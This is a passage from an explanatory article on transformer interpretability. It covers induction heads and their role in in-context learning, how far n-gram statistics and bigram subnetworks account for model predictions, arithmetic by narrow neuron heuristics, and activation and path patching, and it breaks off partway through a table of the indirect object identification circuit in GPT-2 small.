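2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the second "violet". Its query comes from the current token, so it amounts to a search for positions that come right after a "violet".
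3. The head's keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "seven" matches the query, so most of the attention goes to "seven".
4. The head's value at "seven" carries the identity of the token there. The head writes this into the stream at the second "violet", which raises the logit of "seven".

If the next token is indeed "seven", the same steps at that position lead to "cork", and the model can repeat the whole row.

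The head's QK circuit performs steps 2 and 3, and its OV circuit performs step 4. The edge from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys makes the two heads a circuit, because neither could do the job alone. A single head computes each attention score from what is in the stream at two positions. Without an earlier layer, the stream at "seven" holds nothing about the token before it, so a head at the second "violet" can't use that token to attend to "seven". This is why standard one-layer transformers can't form induction heads.

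In an example with invented numbers, the induction head raises the logit of "seven" from 0 to 12, while the other 49,999 logits stay at 0. Since *e*^12 is about 162,755, the probability of "seven" becomes 162,755 / (162,755 + 49,999), or about 0.76. The circuit reduces the error from 10.8 nats to 0.27.

The four steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) make this point in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* when they distinguish induction heads from a memorised table of n-gram statistics. They named the heads after inductive reasoning because the heads, in effect, infer from one case in the prompt that the same thing will happen again.

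### How well does this description fit real heads?

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Real heads do this to varying degrees, so researchers give each one a score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a row of *N* = 1,000 tokens, repeated once, and this formula:

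*I* = 1/(*N* − 1) × the sum of *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1) for *i* from *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the head at position *i* gives to position *j*. In the "violet" example the row has four tokens, so the second "violet" is at position 5, and the formula uses the head's attention from there to position 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which is "seven". A head that always gave all its attention to the right position would score 1.

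A high score shows what a head does, but doesn't show which mechanism it uses. GPT-2 seems to have a second way to produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head attends from the second "violet" to the first and copies its position, and that the induction head then moves this position forward by one to find "seven". This is a different circuit because the earlier head contributes to the induction head's query instead of its keys. The mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, so the models that Olsson and colleagues trained couldn't use it.

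Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the first mechanism more directly in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. He replaced the heads' real attention patterns with idealised ones, as he reports in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. If the description of the mechanism is right, the idealised head should reduce the model's error by nearly as much as the real one.

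For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attended one position back recovered 99 percent of the head's effect. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact matches of one token, or otherwise to the first token in the text, recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, so that A B C ... A B leads to C, recovered another 10 percent, for a total of about 75 percent.

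Matching several tokens is useful when a token occurs more than once. This probably explains why the Google model in the Penzai tutorial needed a few digits before its accuracy rose. In that row of 20 digits, 9 comes before 7 twice and before 5 once, so matching a single 9 doesn't determine the next digit.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Copying random tokens isn't very useful in itself. Olsson and colleagues made a bolder hypothesis, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. By in-context learning, they meant that a model predicts tokens better when it has more preceding text. They measured this by how much lower the model's error was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

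They studied 34 transformers, from models with one layer to a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and saved copies of each during training. In all but the ordinary one-layer models, in-context learning improved abruptly, mostly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference in error rose from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change made a visible bump in the curve of overall training error.

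This evidence is only a correlation, though a striking one. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might form at the same time, as Olsson and colleagues point out. They therefore also changed the architecture, by letting each head blend the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This lets the key at "seven" include information about "violet" without a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should show the abrupt improvement. They did, and in two-layer models the improvement came earlier than before. This evidence is experimental rather than observational, but it shows only that making induction easier is enough to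 produce the improvement. Large models could also use other mechanisms.

The strongest evidence came from ablations. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero, while holding the attention patterns at their values from the intact model, and measured in-context learning again. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that these heads accounted for most of it, because heads and MLPs interact in complicated ways.

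The researchers ran these ablations only on models with one to six layers, because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. They rated their evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning as "strong" and causal for small models without MLPs, "medium" and causal for small models with MLPs, and "medium" and correlational for large models.

They also gave examples of induction heads in the 40-layer model that did more than copy. When the prompt repeated a sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the corresponding words in another language. Another worked on lines of invented text, each labelled by the kinds of words it contained. At "January bird" it attended mainly to an earlier "April fish", which also paired a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shared a word. On similar problems, it put about 65 percent of its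 attention on the right places. Both heads also met the definition based on random tokens. The examples make it plausible that induction heads can match similar things as well as identical ones, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

### What later ablations found

Later experiments that ablated induction heads in larger models mostly support the original account for copying and similar tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all the induction heads from three models while they predicted synthetic token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. It also dropped severely in the model with 3 billion weights, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the damage wasn't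 just due to the number of heads removed.

Induction heads may not do the copying alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it covers, with top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Setting the strongest one to zero made the models worse at copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. In a model with 70 million weights, the copying score changed by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. This shows that a diagram with only two heads leaves out something the model needs, but not that the MLP does more of the copying, because an MLP is a much bigger part to remove than one head.

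The hypothesis about in-context learning held up less well, partly because people use the term for two things. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean that a model's predictions improve later in a text. Most researchers mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model has to do the next one. For instance, the right continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which literal copying can't supply because it isn't in the prompt.

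Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and inserted the average into the model. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

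Some heads act as both induction heads and function vector heads, so a simple ablation can give the wrong impression. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the induction heads that were also strong function vector heads, the effect in models with more than a billion weights was about the same as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy when they spared the strongest induction heads. Across the 12 models they tested, which had up to 7 billion weights, the gap between the effects of removing each kind of head grew with model size. In the smallest, the two kinds mattered about equally.

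The result was different on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in other transformers. It also reports that the damage from removing induction heads grew at later positions in the text, while the damage from removing function vector heads mostly levelled off. This is expected if induction heads copy, because a longer text contains more to copy from.

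So the two results don't contradict each other much. Induction heads help a model reuse what has already appeared in a text, and function vector heads matter more when the model has to work out a task from examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some of the heads that contribute most to function vectors show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

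Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning indirectly, by helping other heads to form. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training, and that no heads changed in the opposite direction. They speculated that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

Şahin and colleagues tested this idea by training a model without counting its error on any token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair, which removed most of the incentive to learn induction. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random tokens with 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model. A third model, for which they left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5 percent, so the difference came from which tokens they left out.

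The model with little incentive to copy was also much worse at predicting ordinary text, with an error of 3.76 nats instead of 2.67. But it could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks where the answer isn't simply copied from the prompt, its average accuracy at the end of training was 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still happen to appear among the examples. In the cases where it didn't, the model with little incentive to copy did better, with 22.1 percent against 15.1 percent.

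This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need strong induction heads to form abruptly, but weaker evidence that it needs no induction at all, because the altered training produced fewer and weaker induction heads without eliminating them. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was still about a third of the ordinary model's.

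## Can a circuit itself carry out token statistics?

A circuit can carry out token statistics. Predicting the next token from how often tokens follow one another is a function, and part of a network can compute it like any other. The induction circuit can copy sequences that no table of these counts contains, but models also make many predictions that could come from such a table, and something inside the network has to produce those too.

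### How well n-gram rules match a model's output

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often a transformer makes the same prediction as simple rules based on counts from the training data. Each rule keeps a recent token, ignores it, or replaces it with a wildcard that any token can fill. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. Another ignores "tired" and looks up what followed "the dog", and a third looks up what followed "the", any one token, and then "dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are hundreds of these rules.

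Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each token in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 78 or 79 percent of the time, depending on how Nguyen measured closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the top predictions matched 68 percent of the time.

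These figures are less impressive than they sound, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one may match by luck. A fixed procedure, which always used the longest run of up to seven tokens found in the training data, agreed with the transformer only 56.7 percent of the time. In one example story, several of the chosen rules also relied on a context that occurred only once or twice in the training data.

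Nguyen says the n-gram rules are descriptions, not explanations, because an explanation would predict in advance which rule the transformer will follow. Nguyen also thinks the best models go well beyond these rules, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### N-gram phases in training

Language models resemble n-gram models most closely early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers over 1,400 copies of models saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use standard attention.

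The researchers tested the models on words in sentences that weren't in the training data. At each point in training, they fitted a formula with three ingredients:

log-probability of a word ≈ *a* × (log of its frequency) + *b* × (log of its 5-gram probability) + *c* × (similarity in meaning to the preceding words) + a constant

In all the models, the weight on frequency, *a*, rose sharply at first, then fell while the weight on the 5-gram probability, *b*, rose. Eventually both changed more slowly. When the researchers compared the models with each kind of n-gram separately, the correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for bigrams, then for trigrams and so on.

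The formula fitted best when the effect of word frequency peaked, before the models had learned much about longer sequences. At that point it accounted for between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. The fit later got worse, especially for the largest models, but after the earliest steps of training the formula always accounted for at least half of the variation.

Half is still a lot, but it doesn't show that the models contain n-gram tables. Any system that predicts English well will give high probabilities to common words and phrases, however it works, so its predictions will correlate with n-gram probabilities.

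*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) provides more direct evidence by deriving approximate formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. In these formulas, each set of weights is a simple combination of three kinds of statistics from the training text: which tokens follow which, which tokens are interchangeable, and how tokens relate to their contexts. Token statistics therefore largely determine the weights, at least at that stage.

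### A transformer with no layers

The simplest example of a network that computes a token statistic is a transformer with no attention heads or MLPs. It looks up the current token's embedding and applies the unembedding straight away, so its whole computation is one matrix product:

*T* = *W*_U *W*_E

As Elhage and colleagues explain, this model can't move information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one. *T* has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts best when the entries match the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. In the earlier example, "for" was followed by "the" with probability 0.24 and by "all" with probability 0.03, so the logit of "the" should be higher than that of "all" by ln(0.24/0.03), or about 2.08.

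Even this model doesn't store the table entry by entry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a stream of 512 numbers, *T* has 2.5 billion entries, but *W*_U and *W*_E together have only about 51 million weights. Each weight affects many entries, so the model can only approximate most tables of bigram counts.

Every transformer contains this path, because the embedding stays in the residual stream until the unembedding is applied. The path is the edge in the computational graph that runs straight from the input to the output. Elhage and colleagues report that in larger models the path often handles word pairs that general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

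### Skip-trigrams

Adding one layer of attention heads lets the model use earlier tokens. If B is the current token, the logit of a possible next token C is now

*T*(B, C) + the sum, over all heads and all tokens A so far, of (share of attention from B to A) × OV(A, C)

where OV(A, C) is the entry for A and C in that head's OV circuit. Each term in the sum involves three tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C", because any number of tokens can come between A and B. An example is "keep … in mind". They claimed that a one-layer model with no MLPs is a bigram model combined with a set of skip-trigram models, one for each head.

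"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports skip-trigrams from trained models, many of which are facts about particular texts. After "Israel" and later "K", one model raised the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most of the attention heads mainly copied, and in one model 10 of the 12 heads raised the logits of the tokens they attended to.

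The heads also make mistakes that the counts alone can't explain. A head's QK circuit determines how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit determines how attending to "keep" changes each logit. No part of the head handles all three tokens together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" and "at" each give half of their attention to "keep", and that the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and to "bay" are both 4. The head then adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either "keep … in" or "keep … at", so it boosts the incorrect "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as the correct phrases.

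Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind. People rarely write "keep in bay", so a table of skip-trigram counts would give the phrase almost no probability. The head still makes the phrase more likely because of how the head stores the statistic.

### Can a one-layer model do more than skip-trigrams?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that one-layer models can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. A head's attention shares sum to 1, so when it attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. The effect of one earlier token therefore depends on which other tokens are present, whereas the effects of separate skip-trigrams would add up independently.

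A small task shows the difference. The model receives "red" or "blue", then "cat" or "dog", then "is", and must output "yes" or "no". The right answer is "yes" for "red cat" and "blue dog" and "no" for "red dog" and "blue cat".

With skip-trigrams, each word adds a fixed amount to the lead of "yes" over "no". The lead must be positive for "red cat" and "blue dog" and negative for "red dog" and "blue cat", so the first pair's total must be positive and the second pair's negative. But both pairs contain the same four words once each, so their totals are equal, and no choice of amounts can work. The bigram table doesn't help because the current token is always "is".

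Two attention heads in one layer can solve the task. Head 1 attends almost entirely to "blue" if that word is present, and otherwise to the animal. Head 2 does the same with "red". Attending to a colour adds nothing to either answer.

| Prompt | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 raises | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cat is | cat | yes | red | nothing |
| red dog is | dog | no | red | nothing |
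| blue cat is | blue | nothing | cat | no |
| blue dog is | blue | nothing | dog | yes |

In effect, each colour switches off one of the heads. Elhage and colleagues noted that a head's attention depends on all the tokens it could attend to, but they still described the skip-trigrams as readable from the weights. Shlegeris's objection seems mathematically right. The QK and OV tables determine what the model does, but a researcher can't tell what one skip-trigram will do in a text without knowing which other tokens compete for the head's attention. Skip-trigrams could still be a reasonable approximation for models trained on ordinary text.

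*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) supports Shlegeris with a trained model. The task is a simplified version of indirect object identification with six possible names. The input is two names followed by a repeat of one of them, as in "John Mary John", and the model has to give the other name. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent, while one with two heads was always right. One head mostly added up the two names, and the other mostly raised the right name relative to the wrong one.

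This is weaker support than it seems, because the names always appear in the same three positions. Adding 1 to the logit of each name in the first two positions and subtracting 1.5 from the logit of the name in the third always gives the right answer, and skip-trigrams that accounted for position could do that. The model also trained on all 60 possible sequences, so its perfect score doesn't show that the method would work on new ones.

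### Bigram subnetworks in larger models

A large transformer's predictions differ a lot from a bigram model's, but it may still contain a part that makes bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a subset of a model's weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when they set all the other weights to zero. (They always kept the embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights.)

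Chang and Bergen used training to find this subset:

1. They froze the model's weights and gave each one a new number, *m*, which could take any value.
2. A function called the sigmoid turned each *m* into a mask value between 0 and 1, and they multiplied the weight by it.
3. They trained only the *m* values, to minimise (error at matching the bigram probabilities) + *λ* × (average mask value). A larger *λ* favours smaller subsets.
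4. As training went on, they made the sigmoid steeper, which pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1. An *m* of 0.5 might give 0.62 at first and 0.99 later, while an *m* of −0.5 would go from 0.38 to 0.01.

Each weight ended up either in the subset or out of it. Chang and Bergen then compared the subset's error on each token with that of a true bigram model. They did this for GPT-2 models and for Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at sizes up to about a billion weights. In each model, the best subset's errors had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the bigram model's. For the complete models, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.74.

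The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. This makes sense if the bigram task needs a certain number of weights and a bigger model has more left for other things. Much smaller subsets also did well. In Pythia 1B, fewer than two million weights, or 0.17 percent of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959.

The subsets had more of their weights in the first MLP layer than anywhere else. This fits with how the first layer changes the residual stream, from a representation of the current token to something much closer to a prediction of the next one. The subsets reproduced this change, while random subsets of the same size mostly didn't.

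### Do the models use these subnetworks?

A search through hundreds of millions of weights might find a subset that makes bigram predictions even if the model never uses it that way. Chang and Bergen found subsets that did this to some extent even in models with random weights, although the correlations were lower than in trained models. So finding a bigram subnetwork is not, on its own, good evidence about how a trained model works.

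Their ablations are better evidence. When they removed the bigram subnetwork from a trained model, the model's error rose sharply and it produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing a random subset of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

They also trained a mask to imitate the full model instead of a bigram model, while keeping as few weights as possible. The smallest resulting subsets behaved more like a bigram model than like the full model. In Pythia 1B, a subset found this way contained 38 percent of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. Removing these subsets did about as much damage as removing the slightly smaller bigram subnetworks.

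Together, these results make it unlikely that the subnetworks are an accident of the search, but they don't show that a full model first makes a bigram prediction and then corrects it. Most of the later layers depend on the first layer's output, so damaging the first MLP would disrupt almost everything the model does, whether or not that MLP was making bigram predictions. The ablation shows that these weights matter, and the isolated subset can make bigram predictions, but the weights could have other roles in the full model.

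Chang and Bergen call their subsets "subnetworks" rather than "circuits" because the weights don't necessarily belong to particular heads and layers that carry out intermediate steps. Michaelov and colleagues, including Bergen, call the same subsets "bigram circuits". Chang and Bergen's usage is more informative, because a list of scattered weights shows much less about how the computation works than the two heads of the induction circuit do.

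### N-grams that depend on the language

Researchers can sometimes trace the steps by which a network uses a token statistic. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia 70M that is active on German text and mostly inactive on English text. They found that neurons in later layers recognise common German n-grams and raise the logit of the token that usually comes next, but only if the German neuron is active. They call this a contextual n-gram circuit.

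A circuit like this can use words from much earlier in the text, which a plain n-gram table can't. The token "die", for example, is an article in German and a verb in English. A table built from text in both languages would mix the two sets of continuations. The circuit can use the earlier words to recognize that the text is German, and then apply the German statistics. These words don't have to form a particular sequence. In some tests, the researchers put 20 common German tokens in random order before the n-gram.

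To measure the neuron's importance, the researchers fixed its activation at its average value on English text. The model's error on German text rose by more than 10 percent, and its error on a set of German trigrams more than doubled. Part of the increase on German text came from the neuron's direct effect, which is to raise the logits of common German tokens. For the trigrams, the increase came from the neuron's effect on later parts of the model. They had chosen these trigrams because the neuron mattered for them, so the results don't show how many German n-grams work this way.

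The model learned the trigrams and the German neuron early in training, at about the same time. At that stage, disabling the neuron barely affected how well the model predicted the trigrams. Surprisingly, the circuit developed only gradually over the rest of training, as the model came to depend on the neuron, while the model's error on the trigrams hardly changed.

The model predicted these trigrams about equally well before and after the circuit formed, but in different ways. Comparing its predictions with n-gram counts would not have revealed the change. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the change happened. They speculate that it reduces interference, because if neurons represent many n-grams in superposition, unrelated text might partly activate the wrong ones, and requiring the text to be German would help prevent that.

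### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

No training text could contain every sum, so arithmetic seems to require an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that four open models use to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models represent each number up to some limit as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step.

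Nikankin and colleagues mainly describe Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network raise the logit of the right answer. The researchers tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of everything outside it with its average. The circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance on prompts the model gets right.

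They then found that the circuit still worked well when they kept only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 percent) in each of those MLP layers for each operation. Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is in a certain range or is even.

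These rules can give the answer together, though none does so alone. As an invented example, suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 3 to those from 140 to 165, and a third adds 3 to those ending in 8. The correct answer, 158, then gains 9, while no other number gains more than 6.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Using an automatic test, they matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one rule from a list they had drawn up. They then disabled the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the rule applied to, and by less on other prompts. The model still got many of the affected prompts right, partly because other rules also contributed to the right answer.

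The model's errors also fit this account. When it got a prompt wrong, slightly more neurons had relevant rules than when it got one right, but their total boost to the right answer was slightly smaller. An algorithm such as column subtraction wouldn't fail in this way.

The main weakness of this result is that people wrote the list of rules, so neurons that look to them like a loose collection of rules might be parts of a neater method that nobody has recognised. The result may also depend on the models representing an entire number as one token, since column arithmetic needs separate digits. It doesn't cover models that write out their working before they answer.

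### Circuits and reasoning

Each rule in the arithmetic circuit applies to many pairs of numbers, including pairs that the training text may never have contained, so the circuit is not a lookup table of sums. It also doesn't use the method children learn at school. A circuit that used column subtraction or a memorised table could also have a faithfulness of 96 percent, because faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit preserves, not how it works. The researchers had to examine the neurons to tell these methods apart.

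The path from "Barack" to "Obama" is a circuit in the broad sense, but it does nothing more than a bigram table would. Finding a circuit is therefore not evidence that a model reasons. To support a claim about reasoning, researchers would have to show what steps the circuit carries out and whether those steps still work on unfamiliar inputs.

A model whose predictions match counts from text still needs a mechanism to compute those predictions, so a token statistic is not an alternative to a mechanism. The mechanism can also cause errors such as "keep in bay".

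## How is a circuit found by hand?

To find a circuit by hand, researchers change one part of a network's computation at a time and measure how the output changes. Ablation is the simplest way to do this, but it removes everything a component contributes. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry several pieces of information, including that the text is in English, that it is stating a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If ablating an MLP makes the model answer incorrectly, losing any of this information could be the reason.

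Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the more targeted approach of replacing an activation with its value from a run on a second prompt that differs in one respect. The second prompt could be "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark, or an Italian version of the original sentence, which changes only the language.

### Activation patching

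Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so it calls for "John". In all three runs, researchers measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With invented numbers, the runs might go as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researchers save its activations. "Mary" leads by 3.5.
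2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt. The lead of "Mary" is −3.0, which means that "John" is ahead.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers replace one head's output with the value they saved from the clean run. Later layers respond to the new value, and "Mary" now leads by 0.9.

The usual way to express the result, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, is as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

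recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.9 − (−3.0)) / (3.5 − (−3.0)) = 3.9 / 6.5 = 0.6

A recovery of 0 means the swap made no difference, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative recovery means the head's clean output favours the wrong name. The recoveries of different heads don't have to add up to 1, because restoring one head also changes what later heads receive.

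Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, partly because a probability can't fall below zero. In their corrupted runs on prompts like these, the right name for the clean prompt had an average probability of 0.03. A head could lower that by 0.03 at most, so one head that did lower it went undetected. The logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises the logits of both names equally.

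### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

In denoising, researchers put a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, they put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary, and the two tests can disagree.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Restoring the head's clean output in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect, because the neuron still receives a random word instead of "Peace". Corrupting the head's output in a clean run (noising) breaks the prediction, so only noising identifies the head.

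Denoising works better when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can copy a name without the other, corrupting only one has no effect, while restoring either one makes the model output the name again.

A successful restoration is also easy to over-interpret. In the Nobel example, restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", but the neuron doesn't produce it alone, because its clean value already reflects what the head and the two words contributed earlier in the clean run.

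### Path patching

Changing a head's output affects everything that comes after it. Suppose corrupting head A reduces the lead of "Mary". Head A might write directly in favour of "Mary", or it might change where a later head B attends. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which isolates one edge. To test the edge from A to B's query, they use four runs:

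1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with A's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output held at its clean value. Record the query that B computes.
4. Run the clean prompt once more and change only B's query, to the recorded one. Everything after B responds normally.

The drop in the lead of "Mary" in the fourth run shows how much the edge from A to B matters. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route from A to B through another head. The MLPs still respond, so an "edge" can pass through them. To measure A's direct effect on the output, researchers use the final residual stream as the receiver instead of B.

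*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single edges to any set of paths and used it to test the standard account of induction heads in a model with two layers of attention heads. The paths in that account alone explained 28 percent of the induction heads' effect on the model's error. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, mostly ones where each position attends to itself, raised this to 49 percent. An account can therefore identify real edges and still omit much of the information that flows into the same heads.

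### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the best-known circuit in a language model, the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. This is the task in the example about Mary and John, where "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. One procedure that gives the right answer is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains.

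The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to [A]". They used each template with the first two names in either order, and drew the names at random from a list of 100. Every name, place and object was a single token, so that prompts from the same template lined up position by position.

GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts. The average difference in logits was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Any name could play either role, so the model couldn't have done this by relying on which names are common after "gave a drink to".

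For the corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This preserves the grammar, but no name repeats, so the prompt no longer has a single right answer.

### Working back from the output

The researchers started at the logits and asked which heads affected them directly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which they label by layer and then by number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. They path-patched each head's output at the last token, "to". Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the right name's lead, while corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 increased it.

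On average, 0.59 of the three helpful heads' attention went to the right name. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name and passed it through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers called these heads Name Movers.

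The Name Movers would also copy "John" if they attended to it, so something must direct their attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues path-patched every head's connection to the Name Movers' queries and found that four heads mattered (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). When they corrupted these connections, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads "S-Inhibition Heads", where S stands for subject.

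The S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to the second "John", where they could be picking up the name itself or the location of its first occurrence. To test this, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with values from altered prompts, and found that both kinds of information matter but location matters more. Values from a prompt with other names in the same pattern reduced the lead from 3.55 to 2.45. Values from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which swaps the names in the first clause, reduced it to −0.99. These values directed the Name Movers away from the place where "Mary" stood in the original prompt, so the model preferred "John".

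The last step was to find out where the S-Inhibition Heads get this information. Path patching identified two groups of heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first "John". The other group attends to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads would. These heads depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers. In the induction circuit, such a head copies the token it attends to. Here the S-Inhibition Heads use its output to locate the first "John", and the circuit doesn't need the word "went". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the head's output carries the location.

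They also ran the model on repeated random tokens to see whether the heads behaved the same way outside the original task. Both previous-token heads, two of the three duplicate-token heads and two of the four induction heads clearly did. The others had less distinct attention patterns, and the researchers labelled them "fuzzy".

### The complete circuit

The whole circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the order in which the model computes them, they are:

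| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Marks "John" as repeated and records where it was |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Adds to the same record as the Duplicate Token Heads |
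| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
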